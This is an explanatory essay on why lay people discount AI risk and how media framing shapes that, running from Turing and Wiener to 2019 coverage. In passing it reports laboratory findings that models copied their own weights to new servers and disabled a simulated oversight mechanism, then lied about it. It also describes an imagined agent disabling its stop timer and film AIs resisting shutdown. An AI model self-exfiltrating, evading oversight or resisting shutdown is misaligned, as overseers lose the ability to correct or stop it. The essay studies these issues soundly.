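# Why lay people discount fears of artificial intelligence, and how popular science coverage frames the risk

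## What counts as AI risk, and what discounting and framing mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people ordinarily use judgement, such as answering questions, writing programs or planning a series of actions. AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from such systems. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all founding figures of computing, raised this worry in the 1950s and 1960s. Most Americans now express concern about AI, yet many people set aside warnings that it could endanger humanity. Some poll respondents did so in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed such a warning. Whether people are right to set these warnings aside depends partly on which harm they have in mind.

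### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI. For example, a fraudster might have a program write convincing letters to thousands of pensioners. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, lists scams, blackmail and cyberattacks among the harms that already occur.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm. Suppose a chatbot invents a dose for a medicine, and a user takes it and falls ill. Once somebody notices the error, the company can correct the system or withdraw it.

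Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system that is causing harm. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers all over the world, so that shutting down the original would not stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement predates the incidents of 2026. They do report some elements of such behaviour in laboratory studies. In one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Models ordered to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when researchers confronted them.

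The same fault can lead to an accident or to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing program trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training but differed from the one its makers intended, a fault researchers call misalignment. This is harmless in a game, but in a far more capable system that could also evade oversight and prevent its own shutdown, people might find the fault and be unable to fix it.

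Official definitions of loss of control differ in strictness. For Bengio and colleagues, regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers a gradual form, in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. People who answer fears of AI with "just switch it off" are probably thinking of a sudden revolt. Their answer hardly addresses a slow process in which banks and ministries come to depend on systems that nobody dares to switch off.

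An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term describes the severity of the harm, whatever its cause. A terrorist's use of an AI-designed virus would be misuse and possibly an existential risk, while a loss of control might affect only one company's network. Most of the harms that people associate with AI are smaller. Bengio and colleagues also list systemic harms, such as lost jobs and weakened critical thinking, which follow from the wide use of AI and can occur without misuse or malfunction. A respondent who reports being worried about AI may mean only these harms.

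### Denying a danger and ranking it low

Discounting means giving a warning little or no weight. People do this in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some believe the machine cannot do what the warning describes, while others accept that it might but consider other concerns more important.

Imagine that a pollster asks Ruth, a school bus driver, whether AI could one day threaten humanity. She thinks it is possible and says yes. A month later, another pollster reads out twelve problems and asks which three the government should deal with first. Ruth picks hospital waiting times, rents and crime. Most respondents answer both polls as she does, so one newspaper reports that the public fears AI and another that the public does not much care about it. Ruth's answers are consistent, because she could agree in the first poll without ranking AI against anything else, while in the second she could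 pick AI only by dropping another problem, such as rents.

Ruth's neighbour thinks the whole idea is science fiction, yet in April he picks the same three problems as she does. A pollster therefore cannot tell from AI's low place in a list of priorities how many people deny the danger, and has to ask the same people both whether they think AI is dangerous and which problems they put first. The two neighbours also need different replies. Evidence about what AI systems can do is relevant to him, but Ruth already accepts the danger and would need a reason to move AI up her list.

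Specialists divide their answers in much the same way. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One set of questions summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would deliver exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. Of those who answered, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But in general they did not think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

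Discounting AI risk is not necessarily an error, because there is no agreed figure to measure it against. The median researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent, and more than a third put it at 10 per cent or higher. The same paper cites a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.38 per cent for extinction through AI by 2100. AI experts in that study gave 3 per cent. The questions differ in scope and date, so disagreement does not explain the whole gap. According to Bengio and colleagues, those who find a catastrophic loss of control implausible argue either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find it likely enough to deserve attention. The dispute is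 about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them, and nobody can check any of these today.

"Non-expert" describes a person's training, not whether they are wrong. A bus driver who puts the chance at half a per cent is closer to the superforecasters than the median AI researcher is, and Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Lay people who fear AI are no more guaranteed to be right than those who don't. In the same survey, 55 per cent of the researchers thought that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research.

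### Framing and agenda setting

Lay people learn much of what they know about AI risk from popular science coverage, meaning the broadcasts, magazines, books, videos and news reports that explain science to non-specialists. Communication researchers use two concepts to describe the possible effects of this coverage.

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular reading. A full frame includes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a suggested remedy, but many texts include only some of these.

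Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky also described the programmes in terms of deaths, saying that 400 people would die under the certain option. Only 22 per cent chose it in this version, although the outcome was identical.

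News frames are looser than that, because reporters also choose which facts to include. Take an imaginary incident. A software company tests an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and orders it to finish a backup whatever it takes. The agent disables a timer that would have stopped it. An engineer sees this in the log and ends the test. One report might begin:

> An AI system has shut down the software meant to keep it in check, raising new doubts about whether technology companies can control what they build. Researchers called yesterday for a halt to more powerful systems until independent inspectors have examined them.

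And another:

> Engineers have caught a fault in a new office program weeks before its release. A careless instruction led the software to skip a time limit during a routine test. The company has rewritten the instruction and expects to launch on schedule.

Both reports could be factually accurate. The first presents the problem as loss of control, caused by a technology that has outpaced its makers. It portrays the makers as reckless, and its remedy is a halt. The second presents the problem as a product fault caused by a careless sentence. It portrays the engineers favorably, and the remedy is already in place. The second report alone gives readers no reason to think about AI risk. Entman stresses that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes.

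He also cautions that readers bring their own ideas to a text, so a frame that a researcher finds in it may have no influence on them. This applies to all research on coverage. For example, somebody who knows rebellious machines only from films may read the first opening as one more film plot.

The other concept, agenda setting, concerns which subjects people think important, as distinct from what they think about them. The classic study is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by McCombs and Shaw. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked each to name the key issues. Over the same weeks, they classified the political content of the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The emphasis these media gave to the issues correlated with the voters' emphasis at 0.967, where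 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but "is stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

McCombs and Shaw did not claim to have proved that media coverage influenced voters. The media and voters might both have been responding to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought this unlikely, since few voters had any other source of information about the campaign, but they compared voters as a group with the media as a group and did not link any one person's opinions to what that person read. The study also covered only one town and one election.

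For AI risk, agenda setting mainly affects how highly people rank the subject, while framing mainly affects what they think the danger is and whether they believe in it. For example, a country's newspapers may make AI important to readers by covering it every day, but frame it almost entirely as a matter of jobs.

### How researchers make the evidence

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, 12.4 per cent on survey experiments and 3.2 per cent on analysis of news media. These works therefore provide much more evidence about what people say than about how coverage affects them.

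An opinion poll with a well-drawn sample can show how many people in a population give a particular answer to a question at a given time, but on its own it cannot show why. Answers also depend on the question's wording, sometimes drastically. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outdo people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

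Even identical wording does not make two polls comparable. The signatories of the 2023 warning asked for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used this sentence. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and in 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The polls differ in population, date and setting, so the gap does not show that education makes people less worried or that the alarm faded within a year. The word "alongside" also lets people agree without choosing between risks, so Ruth could agree with the sentence and still leave AI off her list.

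Self-selected samples raise a separate difficulty. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers who received the 2023 survey. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk point of view for granted. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes had all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent.

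That is a fair answer to the charge that one odd phrase drove the result, but not to Dietterich's objection, since all four questions mention extinction. About six in seven of the invited researchers also did not take part. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but such a check compares known characteristics such as seniority and can miss people who decline because of their opinions. A team at University College London put its own questions to more than 4,000 AI researchers and reached a different headline finding, which Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sums up as "Our survey suggests not".

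A content analysis codes many texts by fixed rules and counts what they contain. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a recent, large example. The researchers gathered English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had a language model pick out and summarise every negative effect they mentioned. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand and agreed almost completely. The model then sorted the rest. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect, 50.6 per cent mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 7.24 per cent mentioned existential risks.

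Those numbers call for caution. Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from about three quarters of the articles they wanted. When they tested the model against the hand-sorted summaries, it put 14.6 per cent of the summaries into a plainly wrong category, and they dropped the categories in which it missed too much. The 7.24 per cent figure is a share of the articles with a negative effect, and amounts to under 3 per cent of all the AI articles the team collected. Entman complained more generally that coders often give a passing remark in the last paragraph the same weight as a headline, so the total may misrepresent what most readers pick up. A content analysis of what outlets published also cannot show what anybody believed afterwards.

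To establish cause more cleanly than a poll or content analysis can, researchers use survey experiments, in which they give different texts or questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents and compare the answers. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the text or question. But the setting is artificial. Participants read an article they might have skipped at home, with no rival article beside it, and usually answer within minutes. Many are volunteers from online panels, so they may not represent the country, even though random assignment makes the groups similar to one another. Researchers can find out whether an effect lasts through the following week only by going back to the same people, some of whom will not reply.

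## 1951 to 2013: the first public arguments, on radio, in magazines and in film

Historians have scripts and articles from the earliest public arguments about AI risk, but almost no evidence of what audiences made of them. The arguments will still sound familiar. In 1960 a mathematician complained in print that ordinary people dismissed the danger from machines because they believed a machine could do only what its makers had put into it. Four months later an engineer replied, in effect, that this belief was correct.

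### The BBC talks of 1951

In May and June 1951, BBC radio broadcast five talks under the title "Automatic Calculating Machines". No recordings survive, so *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) is based on the BBC's typed transcripts. The speakers were Douglas Hartree, Max Newman, Alan Turing, Freddie Williams and Maurice Wilkes, who had all worked with Britain's first computers. Wilkes told listeners that they could count the working machines on the fingers of one hand.

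Few people heard the talks, which went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's station for serious music, literature and speech. A typical broadcast there drew about 90,000 listeners, while a popular programme on the other two stations could reach a few million. The Third Programme expected its listeners to "meet the performer half-way" by giving him their whole attention, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. But a 1949 survey classed 35 per cent of its listeners as working class, on a broader definition than people would use now.

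Newspapers had been calling computers "electronic brains" since 1946, and Hartree used the opening talk to correct them. He said a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". He quoted Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century comment on a calculating engine Charles Babbage had designed: "the machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform". Three days later, Newman expressed reservations. He said it was not difficult to write a program so tangled that even its author could not predict what it would do.

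On 15 May, in *Can digital computers think?*, Turing (1951) discussed the same sentence by Lovelace. He granted that a machine does only what people order it to do, but said that people who give an order need not know "what the consequences of these orders are going to be". "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do", he wrote in his script (quoted in the Turing Digital Archive's *Turing Quotes*), "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought that they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day overtake humanity, which hardly anybody disputes in theory but nobody worries about, because pigs and rats have shown no sign of getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer.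 If it came at all, he expected it within the next thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

The off switch was therefore part of the argument from the beginning, but Turing only supposed that it would work. He argued that a species which has to keep cutting the power to its superiors has already lost its place. In another talk from about the same year, he said more bluntly that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage people would have to expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

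Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant all this. In *Mocking AI Panic* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads his remarks as gentle but partly serious mockery of the people who were alarmed. In 2004, Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, described the vision of machines taking control as "now hackneyed". But Turing's tone matters less than his claim, which can be judged without knowing how serious he was. He observed that speakers on this subject customarily offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, and he declined to offer any.

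Jones could find only one review of the talk. Martin Armstrong wrote in *The Listener*, the BBC's weekly magazine, that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine, though it didn't frighten him. He thought the idea rested on "a misuse of words", because it treated thought as a mechanical process. This is an early example of somebody discounting the danger because of how they define thinking. It doesn't address Turing's worry, because a machine that can outmanoeuvre its owners is just as dangerous to them whether or not it fits that definition.

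### Wiener's warning and the war-game machine

Two weeks before Turing spoke, BBC listeners heard Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, reports that Wiener said that once a machine cost no more than a single labourer, a few people could make a quick fortune from factories while their former employees had no jobs. Jones knows of no other speaker in those years who told BBC listeners that computers might cause social trouble.

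By the end of the decade Wiener was worried about control. Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, with an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People infer from this, he wrote, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy at any time. He thought many of them had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" for this reason. He offered no survey, so this is one scientist's impression of the public.

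Wiener's answer begins with programs that play checkers (draughts). A simple one rates each possible move using fixed weights for things like pieces gained and freedom of movement. A learning program also reviews earlier games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and then plays with those. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

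He accepted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but argued that they might need years to do so, while the machine might finish its task in seconds. Their criticism would then come far too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car hits the wall before he can brake.

Even a working off switch, like the one Turing had mentioned, might not help, because people also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia. A patient with the disease may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his body. In the same way, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

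The last step in the argument concerns what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a magic charm to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener saw the same risk whenever people start a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with afterwards. He concluded that they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

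Wiener's gravest example is a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, since enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to train it on war games, as officers train, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. Suppose the rules give ten points for every enemy missile base destroyed and take off five for every base lost, but leave out cities because the officers who wrote them were thinking about bases. A first strike that destroys twelve enemy bases and leads to the loss of eight then scores 80 points, while a ceasefire scores nothing. A machine that has learned from thousands of such games will recommend the strike. It may win what Wiener called "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

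The danger Wiener describes arises when a machine's score leaves out something important and people cannot halt the process in time. The machine does not have to be hostile, or even very intelligent. His examples differ widely in how easily people could halt the process. He also describes a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner is bankrupt, because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles. A monthly check of the warehouse would prevent this, but no similar remedy exists for missiles already in flight.

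Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that learning checkers programs escape "the completely effective control" of their makers. A programmer who loses to such a program still controls the computer, because he can unplug it during the game.

### Samuel's reply and his checkers program

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. A machine is not a genie, Samuel wrote, and it has no will. Unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical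 as machines.

That is the opinion of Wiener's man in the street, now backed by an expert, and Samuel's own program is a good test of it. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article for *Fortune*, describes how the program worked. Samuel stored a model of the board in the computer and had it look ahead at each move, through the opponent's possible replies and its own replies to those. It could not search every line of play, since a game offers roughly 10<sup>40</sup> choices, so he added one routine that recorded past positions and their outcomes and another that improved how the program evaluated positions. The program was soon beating him consistently.

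A made-up position shows what such an improvement might involve. Suppose the program scores a position by its lead in pieces and its lead in available moves, and at first counts a piece as 6 points and an available move as 1. Move A wins a piece but leaves the program two available moves behind, so it scores 6 − 2 = 4. Move B wins nothing but puts the program three available moves ahead, so it scores 3, and the program plays A. Over the next few hundred games, the program keeps losing from positions like the one after A, and the weights shift to 4 for a piece and 2 for an available move. A now scores 4 − 4 = 0 and B scores 6, so the program plays B. Samuel chose what the program counted and wrote the rule for shifting the weights, but he did not choose the new weights, and he might have advised against B if asked beforehand.

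Samuel put B in only in the sense that it followed from his program and the games it had played, a sense Turing had already granted in 1951. That is not reassuring, because by the same standard he would have put in a catastrophic move too. He did not know B to be the better move, or he would have played such moves himself and lost less often. By Burck's account, Samuel insisted that the program won only through its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a man years. He was probably right, and Wiener had made the same point about criticism, since an explanation that takes years is no help during the game.

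Samuel's argument does hold up well, however, on the program's aim. He wanted it to win at checkers, and it never acquired any other aim, however many games it played. Changing its weights from 6 and 1 to 4 and 2 would not make a computer resent its owner. This case doesn't support the idea that a machine will develop a will simply because it becomes faster or more skilful.

Even so, the program's aim was easy to preserve, because a computer can check exactly whether it has won a game of checkers. The coin-collecting program that Bengio and colleagues describe learned in training to head for a particular spot, which nobody had asked it to do. One can still call this aim "put in", because it followed by rule from what the programmers did, but Samuel needed the phrase to mean that somebody intended it.

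Samuel's argument fails where he infers that a machine without a will poses no danger. The war-game machine has no will either, and it is dangerous because it carries out the scoring rules to the letter. Wiener used genies because they are literal-minded, not because they are magical, so Samuel was agreeing with him by insisting that a machine follows its instructions. Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with the phrase "subsidiary intentions." A machine with almost any task will do better at it if it stays in operation, so staying in operation could become a subsidiary intention even if nobody wrote it down. Researchers now call this an instrumental goal, and much of the later dispute about switching machines off concerns it.

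By 1964 Samuel also expected that programs would modify their own rules and even design more powerful computers, but only after people had shown them how. To do that, people would need a still greater understanding themselves, so man would "necessarily be on top". Samuel's own checkers program fits this argument poorly. He had needed to understand how a program could learn from its games, but he had not needed to understand checkers as well as the program eventually played it. Today's developers fit the argument even less well, because they write the training procedure but cannot fully explain the resulting model.

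### The dispute in magazines

*U.S. News & World Report* interviewed Wiener in February 1964, a few weeks before he died, and asked him whether computers might someday get the upper hand over people. Wiener said that the danger was real if people did not take a realistic attitude, and he blamed it mainly on intellectual laziness. He was the only authority in the interview, without Samuel there to contradict him. Readers would have come away with a warning about people who let machines make decisions that people ought to make themselves.

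Burck's article in *Fortune* that October was much longer and much calmer. He sorted the public's fears into three kinds. Computers might put intolerable numbers of people out of work. They might become so intelligent that they pushed people into a humiliating, inferior role. Or people might find computers' neat answers so attractive that they let them make moral and social decisions. He gave unemployment one paragraph, because an earlier article in the series had covered it, and spent the rest of the article on the other two fears.

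Burck relied almost entirely on researchers as his authorities, and he gave the most respectful treatment to Samuel, whom he described as "close to center" in the field. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who expected that a program would one day do practically everything a human brain can do, appear under the heading "The optimistic extremists". That heading is a frame in Entman's sense. It presents a machine equal to people as something that enthusiasts hope for too eagerly, which gives the reader little reason to ask what would follow if they were right. Wiener, the best-known person to have asked that question, does not appear in the article.

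The enthusiasts got their dates wrong. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by that in 1964, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. One of the reassuring numbers in the article, however, has a much larger error. Burck reports an estimate that copying all the cells and connections of a brain, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, would cost more than $1 quintillion. He also writes that the brain has roughly 10 billion cells, each with 100 connections on average. At those prices the cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion, which is about a hundred-millionth of the printed figure. The total would reach a quintillion dollars only if every cell were connected to every other.

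Burck was fairer to the fear that people would hand over their decisions. He summarised an article in *Science* by David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler. They feared that people would accept a computer's partial answers as complete, and that military systems would react too fast for the officers who nominally made the judgements. This is close to Wiener's point about time. Burck allowed that only fools would ignore the warning, but gave two reasons not to worry. He argued that a company that left its judgement to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors, and that the existence of the warnings was evidence that people would probably heed them.

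Neither reason is strong. Relying on a machine's judgement puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage only if that judgement is worse than a person's or no faster. Where speed wins, competition pushes firms to rely on machines. The warnings protect people only if they act on them, and an article that ends by telling readers that all will probably be well gives them less reason to act.

Other writers pointed to what computers could not yet do. In August 1965 *Harper's* published Lucy Eisenberg's "What Computers Can't Do", part of which the magazine reprinted in 2024 as *A Jangling Noise of Words*. She begins with Pandemonium, a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could recognise the letters of "RAT" but not "Rat". This was a useful report on computers in 1965 and a good corrective to talk of electronic brains, but it gave readers no indication of how long the limitation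 would last.

*The Mind in the Machine*, an essay by Roger Rosenblatt published in Time in the early 1980s, shows how little the terms of the dispute had changed. It opens with the death of a man whom a factory robot in Japan had crushed the year before. Rosenblatt treats this fairly ordinary industrial accident as part of the talk that machines threaten "human preeminence". He then asks whether computers can think and whether they should. His authorities are the poet Marianne Moore and the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that human thought is too interwoven with moods, skills and everyday practice to be written down as a set of explicit beliefs. Rosenblatt wrote that a computer would have to cheat at cards, pray in church and smile at an enemy, all in a single day, before people could say they had met their equal, and that until then "no machine can touch us."

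Rosenblatt's essay in Time named no one who was warning of danger. He wondered whether anyone but "a handful of zealots and hysterics" really believed in the danger, and called the fear "a false alarm, a ghost story recited to put one's mind at rest". He also criticized such consolations, which he thought kept people from understanding what computers were good for. But his own account of control repeats Samuel's without the engineering. He wrote at the end of the essay that the machine "can only go as far as you wish it to go".

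Dreyfus made a serious case that machines could not match the whole of human intelligence, and for decades the programs of the day bore much of it out. But Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner without being able to do everything a person does, such as pray in church. Armstrong, Burck and Rosenblatt each spent most of their effort on whether a machine could be like a person, and readers convinced that it could not might reasonably have felt that this also settled the question of danger. Turing bears some responsibility for this, because he told his listeners that humiliation awaited them.

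### Four films and their off switches

Most people who pictured a dangerous computer in these years probably got the image from films, and researchers later studied how such fiction affects opinion. The best-known films differ a good deal in what goes wrong and whether anyone can stop it.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. It reports a fault that nobody can find, and two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the other back into the ship. He gets in through an emergency airlock and shuts HAL down by removing its memory units while it pleads with him. HAL says it acted because the crew would jeopardise the mission by disconnecting it. *The Computer Moves In*, published in Time in January 1983, made the motive sound more like ambition,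 saying that HAL had murdered astronauts who might challenge its command. The article mentioned HAL while discussing whether computers can think, and concluded that they do not, though they simulate many processes of the brain. As with Armstrong's review, this does not make the danger any smaller. A program with a mission to complete and some means of keeping people away from the switch could behave as HAL does, whether or not people call it thinking.

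*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is the closest of the four to Wiener. The United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer inside a mountain, with its own power supply. The defences that stop any enemy from disabling it also keep its makers out. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, it launches a missile. Its operators try to overload it and then to disarm the warheads in secret, but it defeats both attempts. At the end it announces that it will rule humanity for humanity's own good. Colossus acts without hatred, and it does prevent war, as its makers intended, but by a method they would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

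In *WarGames* (1983) the American military puts a computer in charge of launching missiles after too many officers refuse to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager connects to it by telephone, thinking he has found a games company, and starts a game of "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer keeps playing to win and does not distinguish the game from real war. When a general asks why they can't just unplug it, an adviser explains that the computers in the missile silos would take a shutdown to mean that an enemy had destroyed the headquarters, and would launch. The world is saved when the computer plays noughts and crosses against itself repeatedly, always draws, and concludes that nuclear war has no winner either. Wiener had used the same game in 1960 to make the opposite point. He stressed that noughts and crosses has a complete theory, so one can work out the best play in every position,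 but war has no such theory. A real war-game machine would have only the scoring rules that somebody had written for it.

*The Terminator* (1984) gives the least explanation of how things went wrong. A soldier from the future says that people trusted a network of defence computers to run everything, but it "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), the network starts a nuclear war to defend itself after its operators panic and try to pull the plug, an attempt the first film does not mention. In both films, people fight the network for decades, mostly with guns.

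Samuel would have had a good reply to anyone worried by *The Terminator*. Connecting a computer to enough equipment does not by itself make it see humanity as its enemy, and the first film offers hardly any other explanation. He would have had a much harder time with *Colossus* or *WarGames*, because in those films the computer keeps doing the job that people gave it.

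## 2014 to 2022: popular science takes up superintelligent AI

In July 2014, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, a dense academic book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that became a bestseller. Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything. He argued that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit on its aims, so even an extremely capable machine could have a silly one. In his best-known example, a machine built only to make paper clips turns everything within its reach into paper clips, including people. He also warned that a machine might behave well only until its makers could no longer correct it, in which case good test results would prove little.

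Famous people also took up the subject that year. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* about *Transcendence*, a new film in which a dying researcher's mind lives on in a computer. They warned that it could be a historic mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, tempting as that was. In August the businessman Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In December, when the BBC asked Hawking about the new software that helped him write and speak, he said that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race".

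The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with such risks, published two open letters in 2015. The January letter called for research into making AI reliable and beneficial, and an attached document listed ordinary topics such as legal liability for driverless cars. The July letter called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Newspapers often cited the January letter as evidence of Hawking's and Musk's alarm. A blog post about *The Economist*'s coverage, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015), objected that the letter was neither alarmist nor reactionary. The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the leading researchers in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. The blogger thought that Hawking and Musk were right to be concerned, but that their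 fame distracted people from what their concerns were.

### A famous name and a robot from a film

The stories soon took a standard form. Sophos News' *Waiting for Skynet?* (2017), a post on a computer security company's blog, is typical. It has a picture of the Terminator, and its title refers to the machine network in the same films. The headline continues "Don't hold your breath", so readers see the danger described as remote before the post explains what it is. The post opens with a list of people who had warned about AI, including Musk, Hawking, Bill Gates and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had compared the dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons. The list also includes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who had pondered a future in which AI keeps people as pets.

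Even articles on other subjects took this form. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?* reported on a survey by the company SQS that also covered driverless cars and household robots, but its headline was about the 62 per cent of Britons who believed that killer robots would become a reality.

LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, complained about the pictures in press articles about AI. "It was always Terminator, 100 percent", he said in an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, though he added that he was seeing less of it. The figure was a joke, but the complaint was common among researchers.

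Editors have good reason to choose such a picture, since software doesn't look like anything and everybody recognises the metal skull. But pairing it with Hawking's name weakens the warning. His name adds prestige but doesn't explain the danger, and a sceptical reader can fairly object that he was a physicist. The robot wrongly suggests that the danger lies in a machine that hates people and has a body to attack them with. A machine can be dangerous without either if it pursues a badly chosen aim too well, as in Wiener's war game.

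### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), the best-known reassurance of the period, appeared on Scientific American's blog network in September 2019. LeCun and his coauthor, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, think people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They write that the confusion is natural because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and so have offspring. But intelligence, they argue, is only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal.

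Zador and LeCun argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that tried to survive and reproduce. These aims became instincts even in very simple nervous systems. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so they have had no need to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun also conclude from other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

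This is a good answer to *The Terminator*. Samuel made much the same point in 1960 when he wrote that a machine has no will, and Zador and LeCun add an explanation of why people have one. The elephant example is fair evidence that an intelligent creature need not seek power for its own sake, but it doesn't show whether a machine would seek power as a means to another goal.

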